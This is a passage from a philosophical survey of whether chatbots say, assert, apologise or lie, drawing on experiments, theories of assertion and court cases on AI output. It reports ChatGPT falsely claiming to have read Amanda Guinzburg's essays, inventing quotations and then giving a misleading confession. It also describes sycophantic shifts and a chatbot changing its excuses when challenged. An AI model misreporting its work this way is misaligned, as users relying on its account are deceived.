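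A more relevant question is whether speakers think they are pretending. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, reports earlier work in which participants could say either that an artificial agent had knowledge or that it had "knowledge", in scare quotes. Most rejected the scare quotes. This is evidence against Searle's and Mallory's readings as descriptions of what people think they are doing. It doesn't show that the attributions are true, since people can sincerely and literally say something false.

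People might say that chatbots say things because they misunderstand how the machines work. Researchers call the tendency to credit conversational programs with more than they can do the ELIZA effect. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. As Stone and Stojnić recount, it generated the claim that it was reading every word, though it had not retrieved the essays. Anyone who learns this has to stop saying that ChatGPT read them, but can go on saying that ChatGPT *said* it had read them. So misunderstanding casts more doubt on some verbs than on others, and the test for each is whether speakers would withdraw it if they understood the machine. People stopped calling whales fish when they learned more about whales, but they still talk about sunrise even though they know the Earth turns. Stone and Stojnić say that AI engineers,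 who know how chatbots work, also treat it as obvious that the outputs have their ordinary meaning. Speakers would be much more likely to withdraw "feels". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly recommends more caution in attributing consciousness to language models than in attributing beliefs and desires.

Usage can also change. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living and now means a machine, but this change didn't show that machines fit the old meaning. If "say" shifted in the same way, "chatbots say things" could become true without answering the question philosophers now ask. A word can also be extended to new things without such a change in meaning. People had good reason to say that aeroplanes fly, because aeroplanes do much of what made the word useful for describing birds. According to *Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality*, "believes" and "intends"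 could come to apply to AI systems in this way as the technology improves.

### What people say about machines

Kneer's own experiment was about lying. He recruited 399 people online in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. Each read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist in London, who thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. Ken tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Depending on the version, Ken is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. In some versions the manager has in fact slipped out, so what he says is accidentally true.

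When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was true, 75% said that the human lied and 64% that the robot did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also blamed the two about equally. In every version, about three-quarters or more thought Ken intended to deceive the guest, though when the statement was true they attributed this intention to the human more often. When it was false, the share who said Ken lied was about 10 percentage points higher than the share who said he intended to deceive, so some people said he lied without attributing that intention to him. This gap appeared for the human too, so it isn't specific to machines.

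In the experiment's story, the robot can make its own decisions and Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, so a participant who accepts the story has already granted the robot a belief. The results are good evidence that people would call it a lie if a machine said something it believed to be false, but they don't show that people think any existing chatbot has beliefs.

Other studies distinguish what people say a machine does from what they think goes on in it. Kneer describes one in which participants were willing to say that a painting made by an artificial agent was art, but not that the agent wanted to make a painting, believed it was making one or made it intentionally. In another, people implicitly treated robots much like humans in tests about false beliefs and white lies, but would not say that the robots had minds.

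Surveys about chatbots suggest the same thing. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports work by Colombatto and Fleming in which two-thirds of participants thought ChatGPT might have some capacity for experience, though the median rating was only 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. The same review describes an experiment in which an AI expressed gratitude or relief when participants chose not to harm it. Participants tended to regard this as pretence, but they still gave the AI's words their ordinary meaning, since they had to understand the words as expressing gratitude or relief to think the AI was pretending.

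Words for dishonesty do not always imply a mental state either. People call packaging deceptive, for example. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study of 498 people, who each read about a robot that lied, concealed an ability or appeared to have one that it lacked. They rated concealing an ability the most deceptive, but the ratings alone do not show that they thought the robot meant to fool anyone.

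Counts of what people write are harder to interpret. According to Digital Journal, researchers searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for verbs such as "knows" and "learns" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". These pairings were uncommon; the most frequent were "needs" for AI, with 661 uses, and "knows" for ChatGPT. Mackiewicz, one of the researchers, told News From The States that such phrases seem to humanise AI only on the surface. "AI needs electricity" no more implies a mind than "the car needs oil" does. The researchers looked for verbs of thought, so their counts do not show how often journalists write "ChatGPT says". Mates's warning about frequency also applies, because journalists may avoid "knows" on an editor's advice but use it freely at home.

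Answers also depend on the setting. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing models as companions changes which mental capacities people attribute to them. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes attitudes that a survey answer could express, from commitments weaker than belief to fixed delusions. None of these studies asked directly whether a chatbot *says* or *asserts* what it outputs. HERA's *NIHAI* describes projects now under way that compare the norms of assertion people apply to chatbots with those they apply to human speakers.

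### Making the answer depend on the theory

Some verbs may have requirements that chatbots don't meet, even if people casually apply those verbs to them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams held that the concept of assertion is tied to *deciding* to say something, whether or not one believes it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the reply that one could call a chatbot's output "quasi-assertion" and ask whether it passes on information as assertion does. If it does, the missing decision may not matter to someone who only wants the information.

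Leighton extends this approach to the whole dispute, asking in what senses and for which purposes language models take part in language. This follows the philosopher Arthur Fine, who pointed out that people who disagree about whether scientific theories describe reality still rely on the same results. Similarly, Leighton argues, rival theorists of meaning can agree that people draw inferences from a chatbot's outputs, challenge them and get corrections. On this view, theorists should add further requirements, such as Grice's intentions, only when they are needed for a particular purpose. Some human speech also fits Grice's account badly. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates successfully, but probably has no intentions about what others will recognise.

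Leighton calls language models *norm-sensitive* but not *norm-responsible*. If a model outputs that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a user corrects it, the model apologises and changes its answer to Canberra. But it does not treat the original claim as its own commitment, and it may output "Sydney" again in the next conversation.

The proposal is useful for practical questions. A traveller can decide whether to rely on a chatbot's answer about trains without a theory of communicative intention. But there is less agreement than Leighton suggests. Leighton says it is largely agreed that language models have no mental states, but Cappelen and Dever hold that they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that users draw inferences after reading an output, but not that the output has the meaning that would support those inferences. Leighton also declines to answer whether models *genuinely*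 participate in linguistic practice, arguing that the question assumes a single standard, but later says that they do.

Leighton describes the result as "reconciliation, not relativism", because the theories agree on the facts that matter for many practical purposes. This works when people use "say" in different senses, since each can be right in their own sense, but it doesn't work for the sentence about Madrid. Stone and Stojnić hold that the sentence is true when a chatbot outputs it, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that it is not. Both sides use "true" in the same sense, so at least one of them is wrong, whichever theory a reader finds useful.

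## From saying to asserting, and who answers for it

Someone can accept that the sentence about Madrid is true when a chatbot outputs it, and even that the chatbot said it, but deny that the chatbot asserted it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that a person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She understands the words and may well believe them, but she has not put them forward as true, so nobody could complain to her if they were false.

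### What assertion requires

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017) distinguishes six accounts of what an assertion is. According to the simplest, anyone who utters a declarative sentence asserts something. This would count the chatbot as asserting, but also the woman testing the microphone. According to another, "assertion" doesn't pick out any single interesting kind of act. The common ground account defines assertion by its effect on the information that everyone in a conversation takes for granted. The answer about Madrid has something like this effect, because the user can then ask about "the capital" without naming it. But philosophers usually define the common ground as what all the participants believe, and it is unclear whether the chatbot believes anything.

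Arguments about chatbots mostly rely on the other three accounts. On the *attitude* account, to assert something is to express a belief. A speaker need not hold that belief, since liars don't, but she must be able to believe or disbelieve what she asserts. Williams and Bayne think language models have states that are somewhat like beliefs. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two models of the LLaMA family that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A state that tracks the truth and affects the output functions partly as a belief does. However, the researchers gave the models these statements to read, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot's own answer about Madrid expresses such a state.

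On the *constitutive rule* account, an act is an assertion because a certain rule applies to it, much as moving a piece of wood can be a chess move because the rules of chess apply. The best-known version of the rule is that one must assert only what one knows. Its defenders note that "How do you know?" is a proper response to an assertion, even when the assertion isn't about knowledge. They also note that people who know only the odds shouldn't state flatly that their lottery ticket lost, however unlikely it was to win. Many philosophers find these arguments unconvincing.

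A speaker who breaks such a rule is still subject to it. A tourist who guesses that Madrid is the capital of Spain and states it as a fact has broken the knowledge rule, but she has still made an assertion. So a chatbot could assert things even if it knew nothing, provided that the rule applied to it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rule applies to a speaker because she understands it or because she intentionally commits herself to it.

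On the *commitment* account, to assert something is to take responsibility for its truth. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg to describe how the speaker has to answer challenges, and how hearers who repeat the claim can pass challenges back to her. If Ana tells Ben that Madrid is the capital and someone asks Ben how he knows, he can reply that Ana told him and leave her to defend it. Users who say "the chatbot told me" try to do the same. The chatbot will usually defend the claim when asked, but it is less clear what happens to it if the defence fails, whereas people stop asking a friend who keeps giving them the wrong train times.

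### Reasons to think that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, informing people seems to be part of what chatbots are for, since developers train them to be correct and people keep using them because they are right often enough. Second, chatbots seem to switch between speech acts, such as asking, warning, quoting and telling stories. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" assume that it presents some outputs as fact, and they don't make this complaint about a short story they asked for. Third, chatbots mostly behave as asserters should. A good one defends its answers when challenged, avoids contradicting itself and withdraws claims that turn out to be unsupported.

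The switching is weaker evidence than it looks. An actor playing a geography teacher also asks, warns and states facts, and the audience can tell which is which, though the actor does none of it in earnest. The point about function is better because it explains why a false answer counts as a failure on the chatbot's part, but thermometers also have the function of informing people.

Williams and Bayne also set out four objections. Assertion seems to require understanding the words, having beliefs and intentions, grasping what the hearer thinks (which Tiehen argues language models cannot do), and standing in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They reply to each objection that chatbots partly meet the requirement. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red through its relations to other concepts, and perhaps a model trained on text can too. On intentions, they cite Todd and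 colleagues, who found compact internal states that correspond to tasks such as naming a country's capital. The researchers could start or interrupt a task by intervening on these states, so the states may function partly as intentions.

### What models grasp about asserting

Williams and Bayne think it plausible that models have implicitly learned the norms of assertion, since the models' behaviour largely fits those norms. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested a similar idea with a puzzle from the British philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, because it often rains without people knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts this sentence represents herself as believing that it is raining, and then says that she doesn't. If so, the sentence should stop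 sounding absurd when someone merely reads it aloud.

The researchers turned 200 propositions into sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ones ending "but that's okay" and more often than contradictions ending "but it isn't". People rank the three kinds in the same order. Rewording the sentences did not increase acceptance. In another version, Robin read the first half from a worksheet in class and added the rest as her own comment. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned in writing first, and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so most models were responding to whether Robin was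 asserting the first half or only reading it.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a listener works out a speaker's situation from what she would say in each possible one:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Here L₁ is the probability the listener gives to situation s after hearing utterance u, P(s) is how likely s was beforehand, and S₁ is the probability that a speaker in s would say u. If a speaker in s would never say u, a listener who hears u should rule out s.

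The models' answers did not fit together in this way. In one situation, a speaker believes the opposite of what her evidence shows, like a visitor to a glass skywalk who has read the inspection reports but remains convinced that it will give way. When asked what she could assert, the models chose only what she believed, that it is unsafe. But when asked who could assert "It is safe, but I don't believe that", they included her. Reasoning in writing made such mismatches more frequent. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling the puzzle. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences, but not what asserting requires of a speaker.

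This counts against the view that chatbots assert because they understand the rules. It counts less against the view that following the rules is enough for asserting, because the models were judging Robin's assertions, and people can follow a rule of their language without being able to apply it consistently to someone else's case.

### Toddlers

When a father asks his toddler what she did today, she may answer "zoo!" It is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, since she probably only partly understands the word and may not think about what her father believes. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking, and they think chatbots are proto-asserters too. They don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways. Chatbots probably grasp many concepts more firmly than toddlers do, but Williams and Bayne still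 find it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that something can be only partly a speech act, as Williams and Bayne acknowledge. The abilities behind an act can develop gradually even if the act itself doesn't come in degrees, just as a learner's driving improves every week but she either has a licence or hasn't. Whether this is true of assertion depends on which account of assertion we accept. Belief plausibly comes in degrees, so the attitude account leaves room for partial assertion. The commitment account also leaves some room, since parents hold a six-year-old to her word more loosely than they hold each other. But a child's commitments are looser because of how adults treat her, and nobody has yet settled how loosely to hold a chatbot to its word.

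### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has been through only the first stage of training fails the first requirement, because its outputs function merely to be probable. Models trained further for correctness, or to keep to their sources, may meet the first requirement but still fail the second.

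On this view, hearers sanction a speaker only if they keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to what people think of its answers. To show why this is not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. They find it implausible that the thermometer is asserting anything or that its users have sanctioned it. Low ratings could be bad for a chatbot only if it had interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or at least to care about something.

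Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also can't defend its readings, switch between kinds of speech act or understand what it displays. If it could do all this, it would seem less obvious that it asserts nothing. That is a fair point about the example, but it doesn't refute the requirement. AI agents are a better test. An agent that needs others to act on its messages will fail at its task if they stop believing it, so ignoring it looks like a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that losing doesn't make a chess program worse off. To refute them, one would have to show that the agent cares about its task.

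Schlangen argues that only a person can make a commitment. He says that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, and that only an individual with reasons to care for itself can be sanctioned. A chatbot is hardly an individual, since one model holds many conversations at once and its owner can restore it from a backup. Users can abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, and its developer can retrain it, but Schlangen thinks this provides accountability only in aggregate. In the meantime, users who are challenged for repeating a false answer have nobody to pass the challenge back to.

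Even for people who don't think an asserter needs feelings, identifying the individual who asserts is a serious difficulty. In Leighton's example, a chatbot withdraws "Sydney" but may repeat it in the next conversation, so it is unclear who made the commitment. If the model made it, the model breaks it by repeating "Sydney", but if it belonged to the conversation, whoever made it is no longer around to keep it. This is less of a problem for an agent with a lasting memory and a name that others recognise.

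In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)*, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that these models lack the agency to perform speech acts, because using language is acting, acting requires intentions, and only autonomous organisms have intentions. The "for now" in the title leaves open that later systems might qualify.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues that today's chatbots cannot assert anything because they lack *discursive respect*, the disposition to give another person's goal in a conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly. A friend who tells someone that Madrid is the capital of Spain normally shows this respect by trying to get things right for them. It is respect in much the same sense as a boxer's respect for an opponent's left hook. In a joint activity, someone who benefits from this kind of respect and shows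 none in return is mooching, so if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect. The paper holds that users owe today's models no such thing. It concludes that the models lack discursive respect and so cannot cooperate in conversation, which it takes assertion to require. Because liars assert things without showing their hearers much respect, the paper relies on paradigm cases of passing on knowledge.

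This argument infers what chatbots are like from what people owe them, which is at least as hard to know. An agent that asks what the user needs and adjusts its answer to fit appears to give the user's goal some weight. If it does, perhaps users owe it a little consideration. Or perhaps people owe respect in return only to those who have something to lose by showing it. The second view seems more plausible, since mooching off a colleague wrongs her because she has other uses for her time. But then the argument depends on chatbots having no interests, just as Butlin and Viebahn's does.

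Companies are a problem for Schlangen and Gubelmann. A company is not an organism, but it can assert in its annual report that it made a profit, and regulators can fine it if the claim is false. Schlangen answers that a company's responsibility ultimately rests on people such as its chief executive. If so, perhaps a chatbot's output can also be an assertion when a person or company is responsible for it.

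### Speaking for someone else

A *proxy assertion* is an assertion that one party makes through another. Philip Nickel applied this idea to machines in 2013. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She does the talking, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion or a promise, and that responsibility must therefore lie with people, companies or nobody. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system outputs, so the fines are the department's.

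The police case is convincing, but Williams and Bayne point out that it is unlike most chatbot conversations. When Claude outputs that Madrid is the capital, no one has decided to say so through Claude. Someone could still accept responsibility for Claude's outputs in advance, as an editor might for a columnist whose work she prints unread. But AI companies usually warn users that answers may be wrong, which is nearly the opposite of endorsing every answer.

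Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem, which Williams and Bayne take up. Someone who reads out another person's script only relays that person's words. But a press secretary who has to work out what the minister would say makes her own assertions about the minister's views, and can get into trouble if she misrepresents them. If chatbots are like script-readers, it is hard to say who wrote the script. If they are like press secretaries, they need to have understanding and be open to sanction, which the proxy account was meant not to require.

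### Make-believe

If nobody stands behind the answer, perhaps nobody has asserted anything. Mallory holds that users only make believe that someone has. This view rests on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of fiction, in which a *prop* is an object that guides what players should imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Walton also imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, which people could read and enjoy even though it has no author. In the same way, a chatbot's output can guide users to imagine that someone has told them about Madrid.

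Mallory applies the account to the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. She had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more likely imagining a conversation, since a person can imagine that a program is intelligent while knowing that it isn't. A reader can likewise want privacy to cry over a novel.

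Williams and Bayne object that, for Mallory, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop, whereas it also seems to come closer to being a speaker. Mallory's view also affects who answers for the output. If nobody has asserted that the museum is closed, a visitor who misses the exhibition can complain that the chatbot is a poor tool, but not that anyone misinformed her.

### A gap between the chatbot and its maker

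Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy account for some of what people do through a voice assistant. A customer who orders chocolate through Alexa has an agreement with Amazon, and if socks arrive instead, Amazon owes her the apology. But Löhr imagines a future Alexa 2.0 that keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. It tells her that a film starts at 8 pm, which is true in Hong Kong but not in Amsterdam, where she is. She tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and remind her that, according to the manual, the assistant needs time to learn.

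Löhr thinks it makes no sense for the owner to resent the engineers, who had no control over these outputs, and the assistant doesn't seem able to answer for the outputs either. He calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. A fatal accident with a self-driving car concerns the whole community, but a false statement or a broken promise mainly wrongs the person it was addressed to, who is owed an answer. Löhr thinks people must either broaden their notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude that chatbots don't speak, which he thinks would leave no language to describe what they do.

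The gap is probably smaller than he suggests. A company is still responsible for its product's mistakes even if it warns that there will be some, and Amazon would have chosen to sell an assistant that gives film times before it has its owner's location. People who deny that chatbots speak could still describe what chatbots do, just as they can say that a satnav sent them down a dead end without supposing that it broke a promise.

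### Apologies

Some speech acts, such as apologies, demand much more than assertion does. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz report telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this could be and wanted to help make things right. It also asked what the topic had been, so it was apologising for an answer it couldn't identify.

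Magnus and colleagues distinguish a *rote* apology, such as a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, from a *categorical* apology, Nick Smith's term for the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve typical features of a categorical apology. The person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to take the blame, feels regret, and commits herself to putting things right and not doing it again. Copilot mentions some of these things, but Magnus and colleagues think the words carry little more weight than the bank's recording.

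Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots could not apologise even if they could assert. An apology must do something to repair a relationship, and describing one's regret doesn't do that. It also requires attitudes about oneself. Hearing someone else say "I am angry" doesn't make a person believe that she is angry herself, and they think a model likewise gets no beliefs about itself from training on other people's first-person sentences. Make-believe also helps less with apologies than with assertions. A user who pretends that Copilot has told her about Madrid can learn something about Spain, but one who pretends that it has apologised learns only about an imaginary Copilot.

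The proxy account fits apologies better than factual claims about Spain. Microsoft could use Copilot to take the blame for the $130, promise a correction and send the money, if it gave Copilot the authority. Without that authority, Copilot's offer to make things right does not commit anyone to doing so.

### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot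 as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Since the airline was responsible for everything on its website, Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is easy to see who should answer when a company's chatbot describes that company's own fares.

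In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT had falsely told a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, a court in Georgia held that OpenAI had not been negligent and that, given its warnings about errors, a reasonable reader would not take the output as an assertion of fact. The second holding comes close to the view that nobody had asserted anything. But the user, a journalist, had not believed the claim, so the case did not test what happens when a reader believes a false claim and acts on it.

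In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with characters on the company's app. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the characters' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that they were. She did allow the company to invoke its users' own First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided the question. A decision would not have settled whether AI systems can say anything, because American law also counts some wordless acts, such as burning a flag, as speech.

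The law can also protect speech that asserts nothing, such as a novel, or that asserts something false. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a guidebook to edible mushrooms. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because it feared that liability would discourage people from sharing information. FIRE thinks some chatbot answers deserve similar treatment, but notes that a chatbot may also be a companion or an agent that acts in the world.

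A German court has since attributed AI output directly to the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that Google's AI search summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams, though none of the pages the summaries cited made that connection. The Munich Regional Court called the claims Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a statement's being open to disproof does not normally remove liability for it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the weight the Georgia court gave to warnings.

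In July 2026 a Delaware court let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google go ahead. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), he also alleges that the AI's own output put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this output while complaining that the AI routinely misrepresented the truth about him. Judge Meghan Adams replied that at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour and could not assume that the AI's output was never true. She did not decide whether the figure was accurate. In American libel law, actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly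 disregarded whether it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls the suit's theory for proving actual malice "sensational".

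## Truth, lying and honesty in chatbot output

Users who catch a chatbot inventing things usually want to know whether it lied. The answer depends on what lying is and on whether a chatbot can mean, assert or believe anything.

### The essays ChatGPT had not opened

In June 2025 Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of her conversation with ChatGPT about which essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić discuss the conversation in detail. When Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which pieces were strongest, it answered that it would read them as an editor or agent would, looking at voice, structure and originality. She sent a link to an essay on the website Medium, and ChatGPT called the essay "stunning" without having retrieved the text.

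Later Guinzburg asked whether ChatGPT was really reading the essays, since it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram in its last response. It replied that it was reading every word, and that her line about Madonna and her description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stuck with it. She pointed out that she had not written the lines it quoted. ChatGPT then offered a confession, saying that it could usually read pieces on Medium but had been unable to open one on Substack, a more restricted site. This was also misleading, because it had not read the Medium essays either.

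ChatGPT had failed in this way before. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes how Patel, an editor at The Verge, pasted in the address of one of his articles and received an invented summary. The Verge had blocked ChatGPT from opening its pages. In *LLMs*, Marcus expected newer models that could open links to do better in a conversation like Guinzburg's, but still to make things up. Guinzburg's conversation is a poor guide to current chatbots, but it is a useful test case because there is little dispute about what happened.

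### What critics take for granted

Stone and Stojnić argue that critics need chatbot output to have meaning, and their argument applies to most complaints about this conversation. The chatbot's claim to have read every word is false only if its words mean that it did. Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* when its output shifts towards what the user believes or would like to hear, and nobody can tell whether it has shifted in that way without knowing what the output means.

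Those who think the output is meaningless can reword these complaints, for instance by saying only that the strings are false on their most natural interpretation. Stone and Stojnić object that such rewordings are cumbersome, but this is a weak objection. "The average household has 2.4 people" is much easier to say than its literal equivalent, and nobody concludes from this that the average household exists. The argument shows that critics talk as if chatbot output has meaning, but it doesn't show that they have to talk this way.

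The rewording works less well for Guinzburg's own correction. A text search can show that the phrase about adolescent breakdown is missing from her essay, but ChatGPT made a mistake only if the surrounding words attributed the phrase to her. If they attributed nothing, she was correcting her own interpretation. Mallory could say that she was correcting ChatGPT within a game of make-believe, but that is a strange description of someone trying to find out whether she could rely on its advice.

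Stone and Stojnić also doubt that the intention view is useful to developers. If pronouns need intentions and chatbots have none, developers might train a chatbot to avoid pronouns, so that instead of "I never saw them" it would repeat the whole phrase that "them" stands for. Guinzburg would then have received a longer sentence that was just as misleading. This is a fair point about engineering, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory is about what gives words their meaning, and it could be true without helping anyone design a chatbot.

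### Lying

On the traditional definition, a person lies if she tells someone something that she believes to be false, intending them to believe it. Many philosophers now leave out the intention to deceive because of cases like this one from the philosopher Thomas Carson. A student tells the dean that he did not cheat. He knows that the dean knows he did, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess. He has no hope of deceiving the dean, yet most people would say that he lied. Carson's own account replaces the intention to deceive with a kind of guarantee, so that a liar vouches for the truth of something he does not believe.

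Dropping the intention to deceive from the definition of lying does not make it much easier to show that ChatGPT lied. On either definition, its claim was a lie only if it had some view about whether it was reading the essays. The confession is poor evidence that it had one, because Guinzburg had just told ChatGPT that the quotations were invented, and a model trained on people's ratings may well produce an admission after such a message, whatever its earlier state. Magnus and colleagues describe a chatbot, running on a Llama model, that would not give links to its sources and suggested that doing so might infringe copyright. When the user objected, it withdrew this explanation, apologised and gave another. An explanation that changes as soon as someone objects is weak evidence of what the chatbot believed before. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" also suggests that a model can claim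 an intention it never had.

People who use the word "lie" about chatbots often take it back. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) reports an exchange in which ChatGPT cited a study, supposedly backed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that found 9% more citations for papers mentioned in tweets. ChatGPT later called this a mistake. The article says that a person who behaved like this would plainly have been lying, but that the accusation does not suit software that works like a phone's autocomplete. Marcus writes that the chatbot in Guinzburg's conversation produced "lie after lie", then adds that language models do not really lie because they have no intentions. Participants in Kneer's experiment were willing to call a robot a liar, but the story they read had already said that the robot had a belief.

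The main positions permit different complaints about ChatGPT's claim to have read every word:

| Position | False? | Misleading? | A lie? | Dishonest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saying is putting words in intelligible order | Yes, if words keep their ordinary meaning whoever arranges them | Yes | Left open | Left open |
| Words mean nothing without their producer's intentions, and chatbots have none | Only on the natural interpretation | Yes | No | No |
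| Words can have meaning without a speaker's intentions | Yes | Yes | Only if ChatGPT also has beliefs and makes assertions | Only if it has beliefs or aims |
| Only a participant in a shared way of life can speak, and chatbots are not participants | Yes, as English speakers use the words | Yes | No | No |
| Only those whom others can hold to their words can assert | Yes | Yes | Only if others can hold ChatGPT to its claim | Perhaps, on the part of the company |
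| Chatbots are full linguistic agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it believed otherwise | Yes, if it believed otherwise |

People on every side of the debate can call ChatGPT's output "misleading", because things can mislead people without anyone meaning them to, as a stopped clock does. For the same reason, calling the output misleading does not accuse ChatGPT of anything, whereas calling it dishonest does. Dishonesty also includes more than lying. A used-car dealer is dishonest without lying if he truthfully says that a car has had only one owner and hopes that the buyer will not ask about the crash.

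### Bullshit

Some critics who think ChatGPT cannot lie accuse it of bullshitting instead. In his essay "On Bullshit" (1986), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that liars have to pay attention to the truth, since they are trying to lead people away from it. Bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true, and they may not even be trying to deceive anyone about the facts. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, a student who writes an essay on a novel he has not read may get a good deal right, but he hides the fact that he was not trying to.

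In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. They distinguished *hard* bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, even when its answers are correct, because either it has no intentions, and so does not intend to say what is true, or it has intentions, and its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing text. They suggested more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit, because its function is to seem like an ordinary conversation partner.

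If ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter merely because it has no intention to say what is true, then so is a rock. Hicks, Humphries and Slater saw this difficulty and replied that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech. But how the text looks doesn't affect whether ChatGPT is indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense. People usually call someone indifferent only if that person could have cared. Without this condition, a program that printed English sentences at random would also be a soft bullshitter, and the term would lose most of its force as a criticism.

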